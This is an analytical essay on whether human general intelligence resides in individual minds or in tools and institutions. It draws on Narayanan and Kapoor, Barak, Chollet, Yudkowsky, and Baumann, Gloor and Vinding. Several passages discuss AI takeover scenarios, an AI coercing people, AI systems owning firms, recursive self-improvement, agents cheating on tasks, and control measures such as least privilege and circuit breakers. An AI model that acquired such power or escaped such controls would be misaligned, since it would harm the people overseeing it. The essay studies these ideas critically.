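# Whether general intelligence lies in tools and surroundings or in the individual mind

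## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Human beings are slow and weak for animals of their size, and they cannot fly, yet with vehicles, weapons and instruments they outdo every other species. Many writers attribute this to general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and they locate this ability in the individual brain. Others think human versatility comes mostly from tools, stored knowledge and institutions, and that an AI system is one more tool that extends it. In this debate, "tool" means any external aid to action or thought, from a stick or a vehicle to writing or software.

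*Tool use and intelligence* is a written conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that looks for ways to reduce suffering. It begins with the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann replies that the advantage comes from weapons, and that weapons came out of thousands of years of cultural evolution. He adds that a lone human with no technology has no more dominion over the planet than a lion has.

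The two positions may be closer than they sound. It depends on what "intelligence" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

### Three things called intelligence

Gloor proposed distinguishing innate intelligence, the cognitive equipment a brain has before anyone teaches it anything, from competence, which is what that equipment amounts to after a lifetime of deliberate learning, including learning to use tools. Baumann wanted to reserve "intelligence" for the innate part and use "power" for the ability to achieve goals.

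An engineer is born with a certain memory and aptitude for spatial problems. Twenty years later, she can estimate in her head the load a bridge will bear. With a firm, a steel supplier and a few cranes, she also has the power to build a bridge across a river. Without the cranes, she loses that power but keeps her competence. This competence is hard to classify because it is in her mind but came from teachers and textbooks. Anyone who claims that human generality lies in tools has to decide whether education counts as a tool or as part of the individual mind.

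Cognitive capacity is what an individual mind can do without external aid. It includes both the engineer's inborn talent and the statics she knows by heart. Environmental leverage is the extra power an agent gets from the tools, stored knowledge, institutions and other agents around it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that power is what matters for judging the effects of AI, and that people owe their power to technology. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. It notes that modern humans differ little from their ancestors in biology but can do far more, and gives the capability to alter the climate as an example. This definition leaves out goals. A species that warms its planet by accident has modified its environment without getting anything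 it wanted. Power is therefore better understood as the ability to change one's surroundings so as to reach one's goals, by whatever means.

### What psychologists mean by g

Psychologists have a well-tested measure of one part of cognitive capacity. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that researchers have consistently reproduced this finding, and that John Carroll found the same pattern in all of the more than 400 twentieth-century studies he re-analysed. The statistical factor behind these correlations is called g. It accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests, and two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order. It also predicts performance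 at school and, moderately, at work. Test scores at about age 11 correlate with national school examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Nobody knows what produces g. It is usually treated as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on all kinds of tasks, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, but it could equally be a consequence of how people perform on tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes one way this could happen, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so scores would correlate even if the mind were made up of many separate parts. The writer Magnus Vinding (2017), replying to Baumann and Gloor in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, compares IQ to a country's GDP, a single number that predicts a great deal but is the product of many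 different things.

A more basic limitation of g for the argument about lions is that it ranks people against one another. If every human brain had a faculty that lions lack, and had it in equal measure, g scores would not reflect it, because people would not differ in that faculty. Cantlon (2024), writing in *Nature Reviews Psychology* about what makes human minds unusual among animals, accordingly makes no argument about differences within a species.

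g is also not a pure measure of the innate part of intelligence. Some tests draw on learned material such as vocabulary, while others require new reasoning, such as finding the rule in an abstract pattern. Average scores rose through the middle decades of the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Deary and colleagues call the cause mysterious, but stress that the rise does not make the ranking of people within a generation less reliable.

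### What AI researchers mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Gubrud's description combined two requirements, that the systems rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use them in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

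Later definitions tend to focus on either cognitive capacity or power. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) focus on capacity, requiring the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and deliberately leaving out motor skills and economic value. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss another definition, which requires a single system that can do every economically valuable task. This is much closer to a definition by power, and a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

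Breadth also differs from level. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human level" has no fixed reference point, partly because people have access to different tools. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

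### Four versions of the claim

The claim that human generality lies in tools can mean several things, and people often present evidence for a weak version as evidence for a strong one.

The mildest version of the claim is that human achievement requires tools. Few people deny this, but it does little to settle where general intelligence lies, because achievement also requires minds. Even Vinding, who credits tools more than most, calls the human brain necessary, though insufficient for virtually all human purposes.

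A bolder claim is that differences in achievement come more from tools than from minds. It is an empirical claim, but it is incomplete until someone specifies whose achievements are being compared. The answer could easily differ depending on whether we compare modern people with their ancestors, two pupils in one classroom, or humans with chimpanzees.

Some philosophers hold that tools are literally parts of the mind when a person uses them in the right way, a thesis known as the extended mind. This thesis fits badly with the claim about differences, though people sometimes present it as a stronger form of the same idea. If a notebook is part of its owner's mind, it makes no sense to credit the notebook more than the mind.

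The most radical version of the claim denies that any general capacity exists. Vinding describes his view as "tools all the way down" and says he could count as an "intelligence eliminativist". He regards cognitive abilities as a large collection of tools, with no further thing called intelligence behind them. He accepts that differences in IQ clearly matter in many contexts, but he rejects treating intelligence as one thing that controls everything else.

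On the other side, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is. The page concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists, but argues that generality comes in degrees and is a matter of how much something can learn, regardless of what it already knows. The chess program Deep Blue could play only chess, whereas a variant of the method behind AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, broke records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. This is decent evidence that some methods are more general than others. It does not refute Vinding, who could reply that a widely useful learning method is simply a very good tool. The disagreement would then be mostly over the word, and the interesting question would be how much such a method can achieve alone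 and how much it depends on its surroundings.

### Capacity times leverage

Suppose that power is cognitive capacity multiplied by environmental leverage. Two minds have capacities of 1 and 3, and two sets of tools provide leverage of 1 and 100.

| | Tools scored 1 | Tools scored 100 | Gain from better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind scored 1 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Mind scored 3 | 3 | 300 | 297 |
| Gain from better mind | 2 | 200 | |

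The better mind adds 2 without good tools and 200 with them. So technology can make differences between minds matter more, even while it accounts for most of what anyone achieves.

The gap between the weaker mind with poor tools and the better mind with good ones is 299, and the mind's share of it depends on which improvement is counted first. If the mind is improved first, it adds 2 and the tools then add 297, so the mind's share is less than 1%. If the tools are improved first, they add 99 and the better mind then adds 200, about two thirds of the total.

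Lewontin (2006) argued that causes that interact have no fixed shares in a single result. His example, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper on genes and environments first published in 1974, was two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid gives a fair measure of what he contributed. But if one man only lays bricks while the other prepares the mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who did more.

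The usual way around this problem is to ask how much of the variation within a population is associated with each cause. That question has an answer, but Lewontin showed that the answer holds only for the population studied. For a population made up of the four combinations in the table, analysis of variance, the standard technique for dividing variation among its sources, assigns 17% of the variation in power to minds, 66% to tools and 17% to the interaction between them. If technology then spreads until the poorer tools score 90 instead of 1, minds account for 99% of the variation, even though the minds themselves are the same as before.

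I suspect this explains a good deal of the talking past one another.

Tools seem to explain all the differences in what people can do when we compare modern people with their ancestors, who had similar minds but very different tools, while minds seem to explain them all when we compare classmates, who have similar tools. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), Robert Northcott accepts that one cause may be responsible for more of the variation across a population than another, but argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring this.

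Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add, so that a better mind would add the same amount whatever the tools. The example meets that condition if effects are measured as ratios, because the better mind always triples power and the better tools always multiply it by a hundred. These ratios don't show that tools matter more, since the scores are invented and nobody has a common scale for comparing a mind with a steel mill. The formula also assumes that a tool multiplies power equally for every user, which is plainly false, since a lion can't use a rifle.

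### Four kinds of comparison

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the full table, with the outcome for every combination of causes. Nobody can complete that table for minds and tools, but researchers can fill in parts of it with four kinds of comparison.

One is to give different minds the same tools, so that any remaining difference comes from the minds. Burnell and colleagues say that human participants in a test should have the same tools as the AI systems. School examinations come close to this, since pupils share a syllabus and textbooks, though some also have tutors and quiet rooms at home. The result does not carry over to other levels of technology. In the example above, the same experiment finds a difference of 2 at one level and 200 at another.

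Another way to judge the claim is to keep the mind the same and change the tools. History offers rough examples of this, and software allows more exact comparisons. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without instructions, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. The model was the same, but preserved reasoning is an odd thing to call a tool. If a person did badly because she forgot her reasoning between moves, few people would attribute it to her equipment.

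Researchers can also take tools away, which *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) treats as a test of whether an ability belongs to the system itself. The paper contrasts people, who carry on less efficiently after losing a notebook or a calculator, with some AI systems, which collapse when one support breaks. But taking away people's tools never returns them to a natural state. A modern adult alone in a forest still has her schooling, and she lacks the foraging skills that her ancestors spent their childhoods learning.

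Finally, one can give human tools to another kind of mind. If generality lay in the tools, a chimpanzee that had them should gain much of human power. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because people make tools for human bodies, and Vinding counts upright walking, vocal cords and dexterous hands among the reasons for human dominance. An AI model avoids part of that difficulty because many human tools now accept typed commands. But its developers trained it on human writing, so it already has a great deal of humanity's stored knowledge before it is given any tools.

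## The argument from vehicles and instruments

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, wrote in 1852 that machinery could save people mental labour as well as bodily labour. The computer scientist Boaz Barak opened *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) with this remark and an old dictionary entry that defined a "computer" as a person who did calculations for an observatory or a surveyor. Machines now do those calculations, but we still say that people can work out the orbit of a comet.

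The same reasoning extends easily to AI:

1. Nobody can fly or lift a ton unaided, yet we say that people can do both, because they have aeroplanes and cranes.
2. So an ability belongs to the person with the instrument, and it is a mistake to judge people by what they can do with bare hands.
3. An AI system stands to the person using it as a crane stands to its operator.
4. So people can do whatever AI systems can do, and human generality takes in all of it.

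If this is right, no AI system could be more general than humanity, because any new ability a machine gained would immediately become a human ability too. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to defending the whole argument. Barak defends much of it but draws a different conclusion.

### The intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), Barak starts from two things that many people accept about intelligence, however they define it. More computing power or a larger brain leads to more of it, and whoever has more of it can do more to their surroundings. Together these make AI look worrying, since developers build more powerful systems every year. Barak questions the assumption that intelligence always comes with agency, the capacity to choose goals and act on them, though he does not dismiss the worry. Intelligence and agency rose together in human evolution, but they may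 not have to.

Barak compares intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300 kg yoke 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. If strength means what someone can get done rather than who wins a contest, Barak thinks it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system rather than of an individual. People can combine several systems into a stronger one, or divide the strength among different tasks. The forklift also provides nearly all the strength without having any goals.

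Until recently it was hard to imagine anything similar for intelligence. Barak proposes the GPT models as an example. Developers train them mostly to predict how a sequence continues, and a surprising number of problems can be put in that form. For example, one could give a model the past year's physics papers and ask it to predict the next one. A model that kept improving at this would keep getting better at solving problems in general, but it would still not be an agent. Whatever agent used the model could draw on its intelligence.

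Barak says this agent could be another AI instead of a human, and that developers might make it from the same model by further training or even by prompting the model to behave like an agent. So the forklift essay does not show that people can do whatever AI can do. It places most of the intelligence in a machine that various drivers could use, rather than in the driver.

Barak thinks that if an agent gets the vast majority of its intelligence from a predictor that many other agents can also use, a world of many agents with competing objectives is more likely than one with a single dominant actor. He adds that this world might not be safer. His conclusion depends heavily on access to the predictor. A company that kept its best model to itself would be like the owner of the only large forklift, and the case for expecting many competing agents would fail even if Barak were right about intelligence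 and agency.

### Power instead of intelligence

In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the familiar picture that ranks species on a single scale of intelligence and places AI far above humans. They argue that no one has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a one-dimensional scale. They judge people by their power instead, and they attribute that power to technology. On this view, they say, modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with their pre-technological ancestors.

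They then count AI as part of the technology. Human intelligence is special, they argue, because people use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". They conclude that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense of the word, than people acting with the help of AI.

The argument is meant to change what people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of AI as a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more power, which leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they think societies can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect this to fail and concentrate on making powerful systems share human aims.

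Narayanan made the argument again in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He argued that we would seem superintelligent to a time traveller from the ancient past because we have so much more learning and so many more tools. AI is one of those tools, he said, so improvements in AI improve human intelligence too.

The comparison with the time traveller shows how much people can gain without any change in biology. It doesn't rule out a biological limit, because a limit that he and we share would not appear in the comparison. Narayanan also groups learning with tools, although what people have learned is part of their cognitive capacity.

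A parody of this style of argument predates it by eight years. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. It argues that humans have "universal largeness" because they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, and have reached heights of up to 12 metres this way. It also argues that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together.

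In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, Scott Alexander answers Narayanan and Kapoor with a joking comparison. He writes that a person standing on a train may in some sense be larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. He grants that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein. But he argues that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and that anyone who refuses to say so will make bad predictions about both.

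The parody seriously weakens the claim that no useful comparison exists. If adding a human to the machine's side made comparison senseless, we could not compare sizes either, and we do that all the time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that Alexander argues from human biology, whereas their point is that human abilities come from mastering tools, including AI. That is a fair answer to what he says elsewhere about evolution on the savanna, but it does not answer the parody, where the chair is already a tool.

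### Doing something and bringing it about

"Can" sometimes means that a person has the skill to do something and sometimes only that the person can bring the result about. The first is cognitive capacity, along with a steady hand in the case of surgery, and the second is power. A passenger can get to Lisbon by air without being able to fly an aeroplane, and a patient with good insurance can have his appendix out without being able to perform the operation.

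People can fly only in the sense that they can bring about flight. If "generality" in the conclusion also means the power to bring things about, the argument is consistent, but it shows only that people who control AI systems can bring about whatever those systems can do. The conclusion doesn't follow if "generality" means cognitive capacity, just as hiring an interpreter doesn't teach someone Hungarian.

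In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

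A ruler who hires better physicists becomes more powerful without learning any physics. This distinction should suit Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to stop using the word "intelligence" and talk about capability and power instead, but they keep using the word. Their guide says that advances in AI will often improve "human intelligence (abilities)", and the keynote makes the same claim without adding "(abilities)".

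Their best reply is that the difference hardly matters in practice. If a firm with an AI system can design a turbine, its customers don't care whether any employee could have done it alone. That seems right to me for most economic effects, and it would be a reason to care more about power than capacity, but not a reason to call the capacity human.

Barak's version avoids some of this, because he assigns strength to the driver and the forklift together. But since the forklift does nearly all the lifting, he needs a further reason to say that *people* can do what the pair can do, and the obvious one is that the person is driving.

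### Whether the machine needs a driver

A forklift needs a driver to lift anything, and someone still has to choose the destination of an aeroplane on autopilot. The discussion under Barak's essay turned at once to whether the same holds for AI. One reader argued that intelligence and agency are distinct but usually arrive together. Training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks makes it an agent, and it learns a good deal about the world in the process. Training a network only to predict gives it mostly intelligence, but developers can then turn it into an agent very easily, and competition pushes them to do so.

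Barak expected most of an agent's intelligence to come from prediction, because training adjusts a model in small steps, and a model can't go through trillions of them if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He described a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 as a forklift that accounts for 99.9% of the computing resources, with thin layers of adaptation on top. He did not dispute that people can build useful agents, and he said he was not arguing that humans must always stay in the loop.

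That estimate is about the models of 2023. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes, so the layers on top are probably thicker now. Even if they were as thin as Barak thought, we could infer little from their size, since a driver weighs much less than a forklift and still decides where it goes.

A better question is how much people still direct AI systems. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had also added measures against cheating after an earlier run, and it did not make clear how often people had restarted or approved anything.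 All of this is human direction, and most of it took place before the agents started.

Yet the same writers say that the experiment adds to growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. A person who writes a long brief and comes back to a finished program looks more like a client than a crane operator, and we don't usually say that a client can do what the contractor does.

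Narayanan has a practical reason to expect human operators to remain for some time. His team measured how consistently AI agents perform, how well they cope with small changes, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how bad their failures are. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He argues that, for now, a system can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, and run without a person. This is good evidence about current agents, but it makes the need for an operator an engineering limitation, which engineers may find a way to remove.

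### AI systems use tools too

The argument is that we should judge an agent together with its instruments. If some AI systems are agents, we should judge them the same way. They can already run calculators, search engines and other software, and language models have begun to control robots. A few dozen subagents built Google's operating system after other agents delegated parts of the job to them. This delegation looks a lot like subsuming other intelligences.

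The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises this objection against Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that an AI system can absorb other AI systems more literally than any person can, and can hire people too. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use "human plus AI" as the unit of comparison, so that every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human.

The most serious difficulty for the analogy, it seems to me, is that an AI system can use tools and other AI systems, and perhaps have some human staff, whereas cranes do not operate other cranes or employ crane drivers. The original argument gives tools only to the person, but the comparison should be between a person with AI and other tools and an AI system equipped in these ways.

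One could answthat people decide which tools an AI system gets. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend borrowing the principle of "least privilege" from computer security, which gives each system access only to what it needs for its task. A company can let an AI system draft payments but not send them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such limits, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to make business sense, and they want regulation to reinforce them.

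In the keynote, Narayanan said that a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a dystopia, even if the systems had good aims. He said preventing it would take policy and politics. He described a race between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone, and said he thought people could win.

That is a reasonable political position, but it gives up much of the original claim. If there were no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI could surpass people using AI, the question of whether people can stay ahead would not arise. Narayanan now treats the outcome as dependent on laws and on how firms deploy AI, and he allows that people might no longer be able to stay ahead in some distant future.

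### Who invents the machines

Someone had to think of the aeroplane before it could be built, and the analogy with vehicles leaves that thinking out. *AI is Not Normal Technology* asks how Narayanan and Kapoor suppose people developed technology, if not through intelligence.

They can answer this, since they list improved knowledge and understanding among the things that separate us from our ancestors. The inventor of an aeroplane has engines, workshops and other people's failed designs to work from. So a tool may depend heavily on its makers' minds, which may in turn depend heavily on earlier tools. How to divide the credit is a historical question that an analogy with cranes can't settle.

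The objection is stronger for AI. An AI system that designed its own successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement, would do the inventor's job as well as the vehicle's, which no crane has ever done.

Narayanan takes this possibility seriously, but he thinks the phrase covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its design, a program tests them automatically, and the developers keep what works. He calls this glorified hyperparameter search, the automatic tuning of a system's settings, which has existed for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of all the world's AI researchers, who number in the hundreds of thousands.

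Even a very inventive AI system would have to wait for real-world results, he argues. New medical treatments often need trials with thousands of people that take 10 to 15 years, and a better algorithm doesn't make patients recover faster. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to transform everything within months. It gives the analogy much less support, because having to wait for test results doesn't stop someone from being an inventor. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

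### The operator who only defers

A person working with an AI can always do as well as the AI alone by accepting everything it suggests, provided that deferring takes no extra time or money. If P(A) is what the AI achieves alone and P(H+A) is what it achieves with a human in charge, the best possible human policy therefore gives P(H+A) ≥ P(A).

This is true, but it is also true of a toddler who plays whatever move a grandmaster whispers to him. The human's contribution is the difference between how well the human and the machine perform together and how well the machine performs alone. It can be zero, and it is negative when people overrule good advice. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this mainly to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained people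 at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample to the explanation from speed. Human attempts levelled off at around 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, though speed was not the obstacle. The example does count against that explanation, but it fits the vehicle analogy rather well. The people stuck at 40% were already using computers, and biologists now use AlphaFold much as they use a microscope, deciding for themselves which protein is worth looking at.

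Narayanan thinks a growing share of human work will be of this kind. He said in Seoul that when boats had oars, the people who rowed also steered. Engines took over the rowing, and large ships now have dozens of specialised jobs deciding where to go and how to get there. He estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of software engineering to begin with. People still decide what to build and answer for the result.

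But steering is a cognitive task too, and people could hand it over. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to foresee AI systems to which chief executives could defer on most or all big decisions. Such an executive would still have the authority to refuse and to choose whose interests the company serves. That can be a lot of power, but it requires very little intelligence if she never uses it.

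In their 2025 paper, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a person has to approve every decision, usually either the person starts approving without scrutiny or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when something goes wrong. These could preserve human control without anyone matching the machine's abilities, but someone still has to know how to recognize a failure. In his own work, Narayanan tries to master a task before he uses AI for it, because otherwise he loses what little skill he had.

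## The dispute over where human power comes from

In 2017, two written debates about the future of AI turned into arguments over what had made humans powerful. One was the conversation about lions between Baumann and Gloor, which Vinding answered on his own blog. The other began when François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay arguing against the idea that AI would improve itself at runaway speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost sentence by sentence.

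If human power comes mostly from individual brains, a machine with a better brain might overtake people quickly. If it comes mostly from tools and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, that machine would first have to acquire them or build its own.

### Tools made for lions

Baumann had said that people's advantage over lions came from their weapons as well as their intelligence. Gloor replied that a lion could not have used the weapons. He thought there was a threshold somewhere between chimpanzees and people, and that a species above it could gain all the benefits of culture.

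Baumann explained the threshold differently. Billions of people, living and dead, have made tools for humans and passed knowledge on to them. Nobody has done this for lions, so the lion "just got unlucky". Gloor asked whether there could then be a world full of tools made for lions, in which lions made our lives miserable. Baumann said there could, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, but he meant only that such a world was physically possible. Vinding suggested that lions with armour might have killed our ancestors in large numbers.

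Armour is a convenient example because the wearer doesn't have to understand it. Farmers and pet owners already buy similar devices for animals. A cow can press a paddle in a drinking bowl with her nose to make water flow, and some cat flaps read a chip under the cat's skin to keep other cats out. These devices give animals a little power, but only to get results that a designer foresaw. A person can use a knife to open a parcel, tighten a screw or prop up a window, regardless of what its maker intended. Tools for lions would therefore show that power can come from outside the user's mind, but armour would not make a lion better at unfamiliar tasks.

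Gloor also asked what it would mean to tailor a tool to *lower* cognitive ability, since he thought the whole point of cognitive ability was to make the most of "tool-shaped parts of the environment". Baumann called this a fair point but doubted that cognitive ability was only for using tools. Elephants use branches to scratch themselves, but their brains are bigger than ours, so he argued that large brains must help with other things too, perhaps finding mates or gaining status. Vinding objected to assuming a single scale of ability, because a brilliant mathematician with poor social skills and a charming person who is bad at mathematics would benefit from different apps. This is true of people, but it is much harder to think of an app that would help an animal such as a lion.

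Gloor also gave the example of early humans and their relatives driving large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was uneasy about crediting this to intelligence, because a species does not act as an agent. He preferred to say that humans had occupied a new niche, and that some other species were not adapted to the weapons that came with it. The example doesn't show whether minds or tools mattered more, since the hunters had both, but it does suggest that a species could do a great deal with fairly simple tools.

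### Surroundings that reward intelligence

Gloor gave tools a large role without locating intelligence in them. He argued that differences in intelligence have little practical effect in a simple environment, where local skill matters more. A lion would eat Einstein, but might not eat a hunter who knew how to protect himself from lions. A superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything special. It would have a much better chance today because it would have more tools to use.

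He tried to list the features that make an environment reward intelligence. It should be lawful, varied and rich in data, and complex, but not so complex that nobody can predict it. It helps if parts of it have already been shaped into resources useful for many goals. Insights should transfer easily from one area to another, as they do through a shared language or a programming language that works on most computers. There should also be a lot left to discover.

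Gloor added the last condition to deal with an awkward example he had raised himself. Poker players now have better teaching sites and "solver" software, which calculates strong strategies, yet he thought the best players' edge over average ones had probably shrunk. In his view, this was because poker is a narrow game in which people have already found most of the easy improvements, while the world at large has far more left to find.

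The example contradicts the formula that power is capacity multiplied by leverage, which implies that better tools always widen the absolute gap between a stronger and a weaker mind. Some tools narrow it. For instance, an answer key closes the gap between a keen reader and a reluctant one, though a library probably widens it. So Gloor's general claim depends on what kinds of tools a society accumulates, and neither he nor Vinding had data on that.

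Gloor concluded that a quick AI takeover becomes *more* likely as technology advances. Vinding gave reasons to doubt this. The AI's competitors would also be more capable, and closer to whatever limits exist. The AI would have more technology to master before it could take over, and society would have learned more about the risks. An advance that strengthens everyone doesn't necessarily favour the attacker, so these are good reasons to look at relative power, though they don't show that defenders would keep up.

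Baumann thought the outcome would depend on an AI's access to knowledge and tools. It could easily pick up knowledge from Wikipedia, but not know-how that nobody has written down, and it might struggle with tools that require a body. He still gave a "decent probability" to a smarter-than-human AI achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing what it couldn't. He was more sceptical that such an AI would arrive all at once. He expected machines to become superhuman in one domain after another, with common sense and social skills among the hard ones, and he noted that they could transform society before mastering everything.

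### Intelligence as a kind of GDP

Vinding extended his comparison between IQ and GDP to how abilities grow. Nobody fears that a country's GDP will suddenly explode when it reaches a certain level, and he thinks abilities grow in the same way, through many small advances that make others possible. For example, better materials help people harvest energy, which leads to more knowledge and then to still better materials.

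This is a plausible description of economic history, but it doesn't show that growth has to be slow. A quantity with many causes can grow at any speed if the causes keep up with one another. The world economy has grown exponentially, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The comparison does support looking for the one input that fails to keep up, because it can hold back all the others.

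Vinding also wrote that global GDP measures a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve goals far better than IQ does. He is surely right when the comparison is between people from different centuries. But everyone alive in a given year shares the same global GDP, so it can't explain why one of them succeeds where another fails. This is the problem Lewontin described, that how important a cause appears depends on which people we compare. Vinding agreed with Gloor that the mathematician John von Neumann accomplished far more than an average brain could have, and doubted only that von Neumann would have been good at taking over the world.

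*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) gives a stricter form of Vinding's objection to a single scale. It notes that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be ranked from less to more. If Vinding is right that it can't be, the phrase "intelligence explosion" has no exact meaning. Even then, the worry remains that the power of AI systems and the rate at which they find better designs could grow out of control. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Chollet, saying that people, unlike octopuses, have nuclear weapons, and that anyone who would rather not call this an intelligence gap can "call it what you like".

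### Chollet and the brain in a jar

The idea that Chollet attacked goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

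In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet objected that this treats intelligence as a "brain in jar", something engineers could improve without regard to its situation. He thought intelligence always depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most human intelligence is now outside people's heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. "We are our tools", he wrote. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, drew a similar line between intelligence, which belongs to an individual, and "techne", a more general problem-solving ability that can include the use of artefacts.

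Yudkowsky set out to judge only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and left aside the full case for an intelligence explosion. He agreed that no mind works independently of its environment, but denied that this makes every mind a specialist.

Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method beats chance across all possible problems. He added that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. Yudkowsky replied with programs that predict coin tosses. One of them always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a probability of

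(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If the coin really does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule does about as well as the fixed guess after a couple of hundred tosses. It soon does far better than the fixed guess if the coin lands heads 7% of the time. Neither program would detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, but a person would. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess, though none of them would do well in a universe without patterns.

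This is enough to defend the idea that some minds are more general than others. Yudkowsky's more vivid examples are weaker. He says humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, but the astronauts had spacesuits and a rocket that thousands of other people had built, which is the kind of help Chollet was talking about. He also imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky offers this as a small version of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but people in 1517 had brains like ours, so this gap comes from stored knowledge.

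### Feral children and AlphaGo Zero

Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human company, as evidence that culture makes minds. He wrote that they become "effectively animals" and can't acquire language or human behaviour even after they return to society, though he admitted that the evidence was scarce.

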